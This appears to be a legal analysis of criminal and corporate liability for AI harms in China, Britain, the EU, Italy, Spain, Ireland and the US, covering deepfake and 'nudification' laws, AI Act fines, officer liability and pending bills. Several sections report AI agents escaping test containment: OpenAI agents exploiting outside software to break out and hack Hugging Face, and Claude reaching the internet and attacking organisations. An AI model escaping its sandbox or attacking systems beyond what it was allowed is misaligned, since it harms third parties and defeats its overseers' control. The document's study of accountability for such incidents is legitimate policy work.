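| Offence | What makes the system criminal | Maker's or supplier's state of mind | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producing obscene material for profit (China) | The defendants used it to produce obscene content | Intent | Convictions final in both cases |
| Child abuse image generators (Britain) | Someone made or adapted it for that use | A purpose, for the maker; suppliers must prove they had no cause to suspect | Passed, but not in force as of July |
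| Intimate-image generators (Britain) | A reasonable person would think it was for that use | None, but a defence of taking all reasonable steps | In force since 29 June |
| Supplying a chatbot that produces listed content (Lords' amendment) | It produces the content | None | Rejected in April |

The argument for limiting such crimes to purpose-built tools is that the same ability often has both harmful and harmless uses. A model that can draw faces and bodies has the abilities needed to draw a real person naked. The police do not arrest camera makers for what photographers do, and a law that punished AI companies for their models' capabilities alone would leave them little they could sell without risking prosecution.

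However, companies can exploit that limit. The owner of an app for undressing people could add a tool for removing backgrounds and call the product a photo editor. Section 99 is fairly hard to evade this way, because a jury can consider the product's advertising and customers as well as its name. A test based only on the maker's intention would be easier to evade, unless the maker had left written evidence of that intention, as Alien Chat's developers did.

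A more serious problem is that general-purpose services can do more harm than purpose-built ones because they are much larger. The Yuyao product made roughly 266,000 obscene still images in the months it ran. A general service with 10 million requests a day would pass that total in 27 days if one request in a thousand produced an illegal picture, and its executives could still truthfully say that 99.9% of its output was harmless. Lord Clement-Jones complained in the Lords debate of 2 March that the bill did not address general-purpose models that users could easily manipulate into making child abuse images. An amendment described in Hansard's *Report (2nd Day)* (2026) was meant to make providers of these models assess that risk, with penalties as high as those in the Online Safety Act.

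General-purpose systems should therefore be covered, but by a different rule. Supplying a tool built to undress people should be enough for guilt, because such a tool has hardly any legitimate use. For a general model, the prosecution should have to prove that an executive knew of a specific danger and refused a workable precaution. That rule would cover the chief executive on day 20 but not on day 1, and it would not cover a company whose model sometimes fails despite good safeguards. Section 99 contains half of this rule. Under it, a jury considers reasonable steps only after deciding that the product is a generator, so the maker of a general model may never have to answer for refusing a fix.

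The rule is hardest to apply to models that a company publishes for anyone to download. Someone who trains such a model on abuse images has adapted it, and will be guilty once section 72 is in force. A website that stores the altered copy for a user has a defence under both British sections if it did not know what the file was and removed it promptly on finding out. The original publisher cannot take back the copies, so it has to take precautions before release. For example, it could keep sexual images out of the training data or measure how easily further training removes the safeguards.

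Making publishers criminally liable for every later alteration would come close to banning open release, since no publisher can rule out misuse by strangers. It would also punish people who had less to do with the harm than whoever altered the model. The Chinese courts convicted the developers who broke the safeguards, not the companies that had trained the underlying models, which is a sensible starting point. But executives should be criminally liable if they had seen tests showing how easily others could break the safeguards, had a practical way to prevent it, and published the model anyway.

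## European Union: company fines from Brussels, criminal law from member states

Since 2 December 2026, EU law has banned image tools that predictably make sexual pictures of real people without their consent, unless the supplier has reasonable safeguards. The ban covers general-purpose tools as well as purpose-built ones, so it goes further than Britain's section 99. But the penalty is a fine on the supplier, which is normally a company. Each of the 27 member states determines in its own law whether an executive can go to prison.

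This division comes from the EU's treaties. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, and the Digital Services Act both rest largely on the EU's power to regulate the internal market. Criminal law normally requires a directive, which obliges member states to create an offence but leaves them to write it. National prosecutors then bring the cases. The EU can issue such directives mainly for a fixed list of serious crimes, including terrorism, computer crime and the sexual exploitation of women and children.

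### Fines on companies

Article 99 of the AI Act sets three ceilings for fines on companies that supply or use AI systems. Each ceiling is the higher of a fixed sum and a percentage of the company's worldwide annual turnover, except for small companies, which get the lower of the two.

- €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for prohibited practices.
- €15 million or 3% for most other breaches.
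- €7.5 million or 1% for giving the authorities incorrect or misleading information.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, separately fines the makers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The European Commission's *Article 101* again sets the ceiling at €15 million or 3% and requires the maker to have acted intentionally or negligently. The Commission can also impose this fine on a maker that misleads it or denies it access to a model. These powers apply from 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

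An executive who misleads the Commission exposes the company to a large fine but commits no offence under the AI Act, whereas knowingly giving false information to Ofcom is a crime in Britain.

The Digital Services Act caps fines at 6% of a company's worldwide turnover, or 1% for giving regulators misleading information (articles 52 and 74). The Commission imposed its first fine under the Act, €120 million, on X in December 2025, partly over the blue ticks that X sold as a sign of verification. In January 2026 it opened a formal investigation of X over sexual images generated by Grok.

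Under the Digital Services Act, the management of a very large platform must review its strategy for handling risks at least once a year (article 41), and a national regulator can order a platform's management to draw up a plan for ending a breach (article 51). Neither article carries a personal penalty, but the annual review could help a national prosecutor because it presents the platform's known risks to named people on a recorded date.

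Member states can add their own penalties. Article 99(1) of the AI Act requires them to set rules on penalties for any breach. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, confirms that these may include penalties "of a criminal nature". States that choose criminal penalties must respect the principle that nobody is punished twice for the same offence.

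That principle gives an executive little protection when the company has already been fined. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice allowed prosecutions of two Italians over unpaid VAT, even though the tax authorities had already penalised their companies, because the company and the person who ran it were different defendants.

### The "nudification" ban

Spain proposed the ban during negotiations on the Omnibus. Belgium supported the aim but did not want the ban to delay the rest of the package, according to comments published by the Council of the EU (2026). The final text bans realistic sexual pictures, videos and audio of identifiable people who have not explicitly consented, as well as child sexual abuse material.

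A supplier breaks the ban by marketing either a system intended to make such material or one that lacks reasonable safeguards and makes the material foreseeably and repeatably without significant technical modification. The safeguards must "reliably prevent" it and correct misuse that the supplier observes or others report.

The second test covers general-purpose image tools, which section 99 may not cover, so the EU ban can apply to a company even if 99.9% of the images its tool produces are harmless.

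How well the safeguards must work is less clear. Under an explanatory recital, measures are enough if they match the state of the art and "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such pictures, a lower standard than reliable prevention. If 100 of every 200 requests for sexual pictures of real people succeed, a tool fails both tests. If two succeed, the company has a good argument under the recital but a weaker one under the article itself. A court should hesitate to imprison anyone over the difference between the two standards, and a member state that adds a criminal penalty would do well to require proof that the executive knew the safeguards were inadequate.

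The recital lists possible safeguards, such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering requests and pictures. It sets a higher standard for a company that runs its tool on a website, where the company can watch for misuse, than for one that has published a model for download. Where national law permits, the amendment also allows legitimate testing of whether a system produces child abuse material. An executive in such a country could not claim that the law had prevented the company from testing.

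The fine can reach €35 million or 7% of turnover, whichever is higher, so the maximum for a company with a turnover of €20 billion is €1.4 billion. The Commission's AI Office supervises most tools whose makers also built the underlying general-purpose model, and national authorities supervise most others.

### The planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission may soon test how far the AI Act applies to work inside AI laboratories. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face during a test, and Anthropic said that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The Commission sent both companies requests for information in October.

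*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission wanted more information about the intrusions, including whether they had affected organisations in the EU. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

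The dispute is over Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model or system goes on the market. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that lawyers doubt the Act applies. The companies can argue that the exemption covers a test even if it went wrong. But people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

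The Commission has a reasonable argument in article 55, which requires makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks that may stem from a model's development, sale or use. That duty would mean little if all work before release were exempt. The companies can reply that article 55 applies only to models within the Act's scope, and that article 2(8) excludes unreleased ones. The outcome may therefore depend largely on whether the models involved were already on sale, because the exemption is a weak defence for models that were.

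Article 2(8) does not exempt tests in real-world conditions, but the Commission may have trouble applying this to an agent that escapes from a simulation. The Act defines a real-world test as one that a company deliberately carries out outside a laboratory or simulation, and the company did not intend the agent to leave the simulation.

Even if the Commission wins this argument, the penalty will be a fine on the company of up to 3% of its turnover. A 2013 directive requires member states to punish hacking, but only when it is intentional. An executive who neither wanted nor expected an agent to attack anyone lacks that intent, although the executive's denial would be harder to believe after repeated escapes.

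### NIS2 and bans on managing a company

EU cybersecurity law places much more responsibility on individual managers. The 2022 NIS2 directive covers banks, hospitals, power companies, cloud services, data centres, social networks and many other businesses. Under article 20, a company's management body must approve its security measures, oversee how staff carry them out and take training. Member states must ensure that managers can be held liable if the company breaches its security duties, but can decide what form that liability takes.

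Article 32 gives authorities further powers over the most important companies, which the directive calls essential entities. If other enforcement measures have failed, the authority sets a deadline for fixing the problem. If the company misses it, the authority can seek to bar the chief executive or legal representative from managerial functions there until the company complies. The company can also face a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover.

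This resembles the order-first approach of Britain's Online Safety Act, except that the executive risks losing a job rather than going to prison. A ban applies to the executive personally, as a prison sentence does, but the authority does not need to prove a crime. A ban is less effective against a founder who controls the company's shares and can tell a temporary replacement what to do.

NIS2 does not list AI developers as a category. A company that sells access to its models over the internet might count as a cloud service, but the directive is mainly about protecting a company's own systems from attack, rather than preventing its AI agents from attacking someone else's. The EU would have to add a similar rule to the AI Act if it wanted to remove executives who ignored orders about their models.

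On 26 November 2025, the European Parliament adopted a resolution on protecting children online by 483 votes to 92, with 86 abstentions. The resolution suggested making senior managers personally liable in cases of serious and persistent non-compliance, particularly with rules on age checks and the protection of minors. It is not binding, because only the Commission can normally propose EU legislation, and the Commission does not appear to have proposed such a rule. The Omnibus, adopted in July 2026, left criminal penalties to the member states.

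"Serious and persistent" is a sensible test for a manager who has received several warnings, but on its own it would be too lenient towards a chief executive whose single refusal leaves a dangerous tool running for months.

### The 2024 directive on sexual deepfakes

The EU has used its power over criminal law to target non-consensual sexual deepfakes. Directive 2024/1385, on violence against women, requires member states to criminalise them by 14 June 2027. Article 5 covers anyone who intentionally produces or alters material so that a person appears to be engaged in sexually explicit activities, and then makes it accessible to the public without that person's consent. The conduct must be likely to cause serious harm. The maximum sentence must be at least one year in prison.

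As in France, making a picture and keeping it private is not enough, but states can go further, since the directive sets a minimum.

If executives face liability under the directive, it will most likely be as accomplices. Article 9 requires states to punish anyone who aids and abets the offence, but national law determines what an accomplice must know or want. A chief executive who kept a tool running only for the traffic it brought could therefore be guilty in one member state but not another, even after all 27 have implemented the directive.

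### Italy

Italy has gone furthest in writing criminal law for AI. Law 132/2025, in force since October 2025, added article 612-quater to the penal code. It punishes anyone who causes unfair damage to a person by transferring, publishing or otherwise spreading images, videos or recordings that AI has falsified or altered, with a sentence of one to five years. The offence requires that the person harmed did not consent and that the content is likely to mislead others about whether it is genuine (Orrick, *Italy's Comprehensive New AI Law*, 2025).

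The offence is broader than France's in that the content need not be sexual. A faked recording of a business owner making racist remarks could qualify. But unlike the French offence, it may not cover pictures clearly labelled as fake, which can humiliate someone without deceiving anybody.

The same law required the government to create offences for people who endanger life, public safety or national security by omitting safety measures from AI systems. The government approved a draft decree on 10 June 2026 and a final version on 4 August. The decree was published as Legislative Decree 160/2026 and took effect on 30 September, according to NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026).

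The decree adds article 437-bis to the penal code. Il Sole 24 Ore's *AI: Failure to implement security measures is a criminal offence* (2026) sets out the version in the June draft.

- The defendant designs, trains, produces, markets or professionally uses a high-risk AI system.
- The defendant fails to adopt suitable technical measures against malfunctions or tampering, or measures for human oversight.
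- The failure creates a real danger to life, personal safety, public safety or national security.
- The defendant acts intentionally or with gross negligence.

The draft set one to five years in prison for endangering life or personal safety, and two to eight for endangering public safety or national security. Gross negligence reduced the sentence by a sixth to a third, so a negligent defendant could still face more than six years. A separate offence of tampering with a high-risk system carried three to ten years.

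Of the laws discussed so far, this one comes closest to making it a crime to refuse a safety fix. Prosecutors need only show that the missing measure created a real danger, not that anyone was injured or that a user committed a crime, so they avoid much of the difficulty of tracing a harm to one decision. The word "anyone" covers an executive who withholds funding for a safety measure as well as an engineer who forgets to install it.

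Il Sole 24 Ore compares the offence to article 437, an older offence covering workplace safety equipment. Prosecutors charged Harald Espenhahn, chief executive of ThyssenKrupp's Italian company, under article 437 after a fire at its Turin steelworks killed seven workers in 2007. He had postponed spending on fire protection at the plant, which the company planned to close. In 2016 Italy's highest court upheld his sentence of nine years and eight months, mainly for the deaths. The case shows that Italian courts will convict the person who controlled a plant's budget, not just the plant's managers, though it differs from most AI prosecutions because the victims worked in a known place with a known hazard.

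Article 437-bis has a large gap because general chatbots and image generators usually fall outside the AI Act's "high-risk" category, which includes systems for running power grids, screening job applicants, marking exams and helping the police. A chatbot that encouraged a teenager to commit suicide would endanger life more directly than most exam-marking software, but its maker's chief executive would probably not be covered.

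The Omnibus postponed the AI Act's duties for most high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, and for those built into regulated products until August 2028 (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). Italians can therefore face prison for lacking suitable safety measures at least 14 months before the EU rules on those measures apply. Judges will have to decide case by case which measures were suitable. Il Sole 24 Ore expects them to borrow from medical negligence and consider the defendant's role, how thoroughly the system was tested and how new the technology is. This approach is workable for judging an executive who rejected a specific warning, but it gives little guidance to one who is trying to comply.

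The company can be liable alongside the individual. Studio Cataldi's *Dal rischio algoritmico al reato-presupposto* explains that the decree adds both the safety offence and the deepfake offence to the list of crimes for which an Italian company can be liable. The company generally has a defence if it adopted and properly applied a system for preventing such offences. British companies have no such defence under section 250. Decode39, an Italian news site, points out that foreign companies that comply with the AI Act may still have to deal with Italy's criminal rules.

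The decree also helps victims in civil cases by presuming a causal link between a breach and the damage. A criminal court cannot convict an executive on such a presumption.

### Spain and Ireland

Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, said in Dubai on 3 February 2026 that his government would make executives of online platforms criminally liable for failing to remove illegal or hateful content. He also promised to ban children under 16 from social media and to criminalise manipulating algorithms to amplify illegal content. Sánchez leads a minority government, and the offence for executives does not appear to have become law by early December.

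The hosting exemption in EU law would limit such an offence. Spain could not punish executives simply because illegal content existed on their platforms, or for leaving up posts that are hateful but legal.

The second limit is geographical, because the Court of Justice held in 2023 that Austria could not impose general duties on platforms based in another member state. Many of the largest platforms have their European headquarters in Ireland. Member states keep more freedom to prosecute crimes than to regulate, so a Spanish offence might survive a legal challenge if it punished knowing participation in somebody else's crime, but the law on complicity already covers much of that conduct. A broader duty to remove content would be easier to challenge.

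Ireland's Online Safety and Media Regulation Act 2022, the law that Michelle Donelan copied for Britain, created an offence for senior managers. The regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, can make binding safety codes for the services it designates. If it finds that a company has breached a code, it can fine the company up to €20 million or 10% of turnover and order it to end the breach. A company that ignores the order commits a crime, and so do senior managers who consented to or connived at the failure to comply. The maximum penalty is ten years in prison and a fine of €500,000.

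The Irish offence carries a maximum sentence five times Britain's, but it has the same weakness, because it applies only after an order. It also covers fewer services. The first safety code applies to video-sharing platforms such as YouTube, TikTok and X, so it does not cover a standalone chatbot. No senior manager is known to have been convicted under the Act.

### The image tool in the EU

The company with the image tool may be breaking the "nudification" ban on day 1, because the ban applies if the pictures were foreseeable and reasonable safeguards were missing, even if no one knew about the pictures. After the report on day 10, the company clearly has a duty to correct the misuse, and it breaches that duty by refusing the fix on day 20.

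The chief executive faces no penalty under the AI Act on any of these dates. In Italy, the safety offence probably does not apply, because an ordinary image tool is not a high-risk system. A prosecutor could instead charge the executive with complicity in the users' deepfake offence after day 20. Italian law treats failing to prevent a result as causing it when the defendant had a legal duty to prevent it, and the EU ban might supply that duty. The defence would answer that the duty falls on the company and concerns making pictures, not what users later do with them.

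In Ireland, the chief executive would be safe until the regulator had issued an order and the company had ignored it.

| Instrument | Who is punished | For what | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, article 99 | The supplier or user, normally a company | Prohibited practices, including "nudification" | €35 million or 7% of turnover |
| AI Act, article 101 | The maker of a general-purpose model | Breaching the rules for models or misleading the Commission | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
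| Digital Services Act | The online service | Breaching its duties | 6% of turnover |
| NIS2 (essential entities) | The company and its managers | Inadequate cybersecurity | €10 million or 2% of turnover; a temporary management ban |
| Directive 2024/1385 | Individuals, under national law | Publishing sexual deepfakes | Set by each state, but at least one year in prison |
| Italy, article 612-quater | Whoever spreads the content | Harmful and deceptive deepfakes | Five years in prison |
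| Italy, article 437-bis (June draft) | Anyone who makes, markets or professionally uses a high-risk system | Omitting safety measures and causing danger | Eight years in prison |
| Spain's plan | Platform executives | Failing to remove illegal content | None in force |
| Ireland's 2022 Act | The company and senior managers who consent or connive | Ignoring the regulator's order | Ten years in prison and €500,000 |

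## United States: officer liability and the new AI bills

Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine in American law, a court can convict an executive who had the power to prevent certain offences by a company, even if the executive knew nothing about them. The courts developed the doctrine for food and medicines, and it does not cover most AI products. A prosecutor who charged the head of an AI company today would normally have to use the law on complicity or hacking and prove what the executive knew or intended. Members of Congress have proposed bills that would change this, but none has become law.

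### Drugs, rodents and eggs

Joseph Dotterweich was president and general manager of a company that bought drugs from manufacturers and resold them under its own label. Some of its shipments were adulterated or mislabelled, which is a crime under federal food and drug law even if the seller did not know about the problem. The jury could not agree on a verdict for the company but convicted Dotterweich, who had taken no personal part in the shipments. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld his conviction by five votes to four. It held that the offence covers everyone with a "responsible share" in the illegal transaction, and left juries to decide who has one.

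John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. In 1970 federal inspectors told him about insanitary conditions at a Philadelphia warehouse. In late 1971 they found rodents in a Baltimore warehouse and wrote to him again. A company lawyer told Park that the local manager was dealing with it, but inspectors found contaminated food when they returned in March 1972. A jury convicted Park on five counts, and the judge fined him $50 for each. The Supreme Court upheld the convictions in *United States v. Park* (1975). The Philadelphia warning had given Park reason to doubt that he could leave such problems to his subordinates.

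Under *Park*, the prosecution must prove that the defendant's position gave them the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or promptly correct it, and that they failed to do so. If the officer produces some evidence that preventing or correcting the violation was impossible, the prosecution must disprove this beyond reasonable doubt. Expense alone does not make a precaution impossible, so the chief executive could not use this defence for refusing a fix that would cut usage by 5%.

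For decades, officers convicted under the responsible corporate officer doctrine usually paid fines. But Jack DeCoster and his son Peter, who ran an Iowa egg company, went to prison after their eggs caused a salmonella outbreak in 2010 that may have made 56,000 people ill. Both pleaded guilty under the doctrine, and a judge sentenced each to three months, when the maximum for a first offence is one year. In *United States v. DeCoster* (2016), a federal appeals court upheld the sentences by two votes to one, although the DeCosters had not admitted knowing that the eggs were contaminated.

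### Is it fair to punish an officer who did not know?

Critics of the doctrine say it punishes people for their job titles. The president of a company with 36,000 employees cannot inspect every warehouse, and a criminal conviction normally implies that the person did something wrong. The dissenting judge in *DeCoster* thought a prison sentence required at least some proof of a guilty mind.

The courts reply that officers are liable for their own failure to use their power, not for what their employees did. Officers choose these jobs and can find out what is happening in the business, whereas customers cannot test their own eggs for salmonella. Prosecutors also tend to charge officers who had some warning. Park had received two letters, and the DeCosters' own tests had found more and more salmonella in their henhouses before the outbreak.

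This is a good defence of how prosecutors have used the doctrine, but a weaker defence of the rule itself, which does not require a warning. A small fine for an officer who should have known is easy to justify, but prison is hard to justify unless the prosecution proves at least negligence. The sentencing judge in *DeCoster* did find that father and son knew or should have known of the risks, and one of the two judges in the majority relied on that negligence.

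### Why the doctrine misses most AI products

The doctrine makes officers guilty of offences that already exist. No federal law makes it a crime to sell an unsafe chatbot or image generator, so for most AI harms the company has committed no offence for which an officer could be held liable.

Medical software is an exception, because food and drug law also covers medical devices, which can include a program sold to diagnose cancer from scans. If a company sold such a program with false or misleading labelling, a prosecutor could charge its chief executive without proving that the executive knew about it. A general chatbot that answers questions about symptoms is much less likely to count as a device, because that depends mainly on the use its maker intends.

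Courts also generally confine the doctrine to public-welfare offences, which cover dangers to the public such as bad food, drugs and pollution. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court refused to treat owning an unregistered machine gun as such an offence, partly because the sentence could reach ten years. An officer's position also cannot substitute for knowledge when a statute requires it. In 1991, a federal appeals court threw out a waste company president's conviction because the jury had been allowed to infer knowledge from his responsibilities.

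Congress could apply the doctrine to AI by creating a safety offence and naming responsible officers as possible defendants, as it did in the Clean Water Act and the Clean Air Act. This is politically unlikely for now. In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that describes strict liability crimes as generally disfavoured.

### Helping users commit crimes

Federal law punishes anyone who aids or abets a crime as if they had committed it. In *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court held that someone who actively takes part in a crime, knowing beforehand what it involves, has the necessary intent. But it expressly left open whether a gun-shop owner has that intent when he sells to a criminal "knowing but not caring how the gun will be used", and a chief executive who only wants traffic is in much the same position.

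Two later decisions favour companies that serve the general public. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for letting the group use their services. The Court held that the companies had not aided the attack by failing to remove the group from platforms open to everyone. In 2025 it rejected Mexico's claim that American gun makers had aided illegal sales to drug cartels. An accomplice must take part in a crime with the aim of bringing it about, so knowing that some customers will break the law is not enough. Both were civil cases, but the Court took the rules from criminal law.

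A supplier loses this protection by encouraging the criminal trade. In *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), the Court upheld the conviction of a drug wholesaler that had sold a small-town doctor far more morphine than his patients could have needed. An AI company that designed a tool for fraudsters, or advertised it to them, would be in a similar position. A company that answers fraudsters' questions along with everyone else's probably would not be, even if its executives know it does.

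Some states extend liability to people who help with a felony without wanting it to happen. New York has a separate crime of facilitation, which covers anyone who believes they are probably helping someone who intends to commit a crime, if their help contributes to a felony. The prosecution must still show that the executive had that belief about an actual user, which is difficult if the company has millions of users.

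### Section 230 and a chatbot's own words

The American hosting exemption, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, generally prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post. It does not bar federal criminal prosecutions, but it overrides inconsistent state laws.

Courts applied both rules to the executives of Backpage, a website full of prostitution advertisements. In 2016 a California judge relied on Section 230 to dismiss state pimping charges against its chief executive and two founders. Federal prosecutors then brought their own case. The chief executive pleaded guilty, and in 2023 a jury convicted one of the founders and two other executives. A judge sentenced those two executives to ten years each.

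Section 230 probably does not cover what an AI model writes. The protection applies to information from somebody else, and the statute treats anyone who creates or develops information, even "in part", as a source of it. The company would have to argue that the user is the real author, as in the French dispute over Grok. During oral argument in a 2023 case about YouTube, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that the section does not protect AI-generated content, but the Court did not decide the point.

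### Florida's investigation of OpenAI

Florida's criminal investigation over the Florida State University shooting concerns ChatGPT's own answers about guns and busy times on campus. Section 230 would block a state charge that treated OpenAI as the publisher of someone else's words, but it probably does not protect those answers.

Proving complicity is a greater obstacle, because Florida law requires an accomplice to intend the crime to happen. Nothing the state has made public suggests that anyone at OpenAI wanted a shooting or knew that the accused gunman was planning one.

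A charge of manslaughter by culpable negligence would not require proof of intent. In Florida the offence normally carries up to 15 years in prison and requires something close to a reckless disregard for human life. In 2024 Michigan juries convicted James and Jennifer Crumbley, the parents of a school shooter, of a similar offence, so people who ignored the danger can be liable even when someone else chose to shoot. But the Crumbleys had bought their son the gun, and they left him at school on the morning of the shooting after staff showed them his violent drawing. An OpenAI executive who had never heard of the accused gunman is much further removed from the crime. A prosecutor would need evidence that the executive knew ChatGPT was helping people plan attacks and rejected a practical way to stop it.

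In September, Attorney General Uthmeier asked the court in the civil case for an order preventing development by OpenAI. If the court issued the order, an executive who knowingly disobeyed it could be jailed for contempt, much as a British executive could be for defying Ofcom.

### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July 2026 while the company was testing their hacking abilities with some of their safeguards reduced, according to *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026). The test environment's only link to the internet was through a piece of outside software. On 9 July the agents found a weakness in that software and got out, and two days later they were inside Hugging Face's systems. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) cites an investigation by the evaluation group METR, which found that about 700 agents took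 part in the attack.

The agents carried out roughly 17,000 actions in under two days, about one every ten seconds. No executive could have approved each one, so any case would depend on earlier decisions, such as reducing the safeguards and relying on that one link.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing on 30 September that the reports on the incident would read like a criminal indictment if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) agrees that a person who knowingly did the same thing would commit a crime. But the main federal law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires a guilty state of mind, and no one at OpenAI seems to have had it.

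| What the Act punishes | Mental element for the access or transmission | Mental element for the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining information from a computer without authorisation | Intention | No damage required |
| Sending code that causes damage | Knowledge | Intention |
| Recklessly causing damage | Intention | Recklessness |
| Causing damage and loss | Intention | None |

Cohen and colleagues think the third offence could apply. A prosecutor could call it reckless to disable a powerful model's safeguards, ask it to exploit software weaknesses and leave it any connection to the outside. That may well be reckless, but the offence also requires someone to have intentionally gained access, and OpenAI had tried to contain the agents.

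The best precedent Cohen and colleagues cite is the conviction of Robert Morris, a graduate student who in 1988 released a program that copied itself across the early internet and crashed computers. Morris had not wanted to cause damage, and the program spread without further instructions. But he had written it to enter computers he had no permission to use, so the access was intentional. They also cite a civil case in which Porsche deliberately sent out a remote software update that damaged customers' cars.

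*The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Leonard Bailey, who formerly led a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, would not bring a hacking charge under current law. Elimu Kajunju, a technology lawyer, disagrees in the same article. Kajunju argues that only the first company whose agents carried out a hack could claim not to have known it was possible, and that after several incidents, the next company acts at least knowingly.

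Kajunju's argument is convincing about recklessness but not about access. In 1986 Congress changed the mental element required for access from knowledge to intent, because it wanted to punish people who clearly meant to enter someone else's computer. A laboratory that expects one test in a thousand to go wrong does not mean to hack anyone. The case would be much stronger against an executive who learned that an agent was inside another company's systems and chose to let it continue.

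Even if a court attributed the agents' intentions to OpenAI, as it would with employees, only the company would be guilty.

The Trump administration favours using existing law. In June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directs the attorney general to prioritise hacking cases that involve AI. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Trump has also said the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand. Neither the order nor his statement can change what prosecutors have to prove. Legal experts told Eastland that current cybersecurity and product liability laws may be too weak to hold anyone accountable for what AI agents do.

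### The Hawley-Murphy bill

On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Chris Murphy (Democrat) announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which is meant to close this gap. It would amend the hacking law and set different standards for operators, who put an agent to work, and developers, who build it. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) summarises the provisions.

- Operators are criminally and civilly liable if they know that their agent will recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking.
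- Developers are criminally and civilly liable if they fail to take reasonable precautions against hacking, and knew or should have known that their agent was capable of it.
- The federal attorney general and state attorneys general can pursue operators and developers who commit, attempt or conspire to commit hacking offences.

The standard for developers is closer to negligence than to recklessness, although Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley described the plan as liability for "reckless" design. The difference matters because the most capable models can all hack to some extent, and their developers test them for it. Nearly every leading developer would therefore meet the knowledge requirement, and a trial would depend on whether its precautions were reasonable. Failing to take reasonable precautions is a sensible basis for making a company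 pay damages, but not for sending anyone to prison.

OpenAI was both developer and operator in the Hugging Face incident. It knew that its agents could hack because it was testing that ability, so a jury would have to decide whether one imperfect barrier was a reasonable precaution. The Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws, so the bill could apply only to incidents after it becomes law.

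The provisions that 葉 lists do not name executives. Senator Murphy said that senior executives of the companies responsible must face punishment and could even go to prison, but these remarks do not create an offence. Under the ordinary rules, an executive who personally decided to skip a precaution could be liable as an accomplice. One who left the decision to others would probably not be liable, because courts are unlikely to apply the responsible corporate officer doctrine to hacking, which carries long sentences. If the sponsors want executives to be liable, the bill should say so and specify what an executive must have known.

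Giving powers to state attorneys general could matter as much as the new standards, because states do not normally enforce federal criminal law. Florida's attorney general has been far more willing than the Justice Department to pursue an AI company.

Reports differ on whether the bill has been introduced. Graham (2026) wrote in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that the senators had introduced it, whereas LaCasse wrote in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that they planned to. In a press release carried by Targeted News Service, Hawley said only that they had announced it. His position conflicts with that of the White House and much of his party. The day before the Senate hearing, AI executives signed safety commitments at the White House that Trump called "morally binding", which means that nobody can be prosecuted for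 breaking them.

Ohm also proposed changing civil law to let victims of AI attacks sue developers, and to make developers and deployers strictly liable for serious injuries and deaths. Strict civil liability would compensate a hospital's patients without requiring anyone to prove what an executive was thinking. It is also easier to justify than strict criminal liability because nobody goes to prison.

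Hawley also sponsored the GUARD Act, a chatbot bill that reached the full Senate in May 2026 (official text on GovInfo). As introduced in 2025, it would make it a crime to design or offer a chatbot while knowing of or recklessly disregarding a risk that it will encourage suicide or draw children into sexual conduct. An executive who read reports of such conversations and refused to fix the problem could easily meet that standard. But the penalty was a fine of up to $100,000 per offence, which a company could often pay for the executive.

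### The Sanders-Casar ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would punish people for building certain systems at all. They announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026, referring to the Hugging Face attack. The bill would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator set safety rules. Individuals who violated or evaded the ban or pause could receive up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face a "corporate death penalty".

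These penalties apply to any person, so a researcher could be guilty as well as a chief executive. Building the system would itself be a crime, even if no harm followed, which makes sense if the aim is to prevent an irreversible disaster.

Critics object mainly to the bill's definition of superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, includes any system that can match human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. The magazine Reason argued in November that the ban would criminalise AI that people already use.

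The critics are right about this wording. Today's best models match or beat skilled people at many kinds of mathematics, programming and writing, and the definition leaves unclear whether the comparison is with an average person or an expert. An executive could not tell which products were illegal, and American courts can strike down a criminal law that does not give fair notice of what it forbids. The second half of the definition, which covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, is closer to what the sponsors fear, but a company would have trouble testing for that ability safely.

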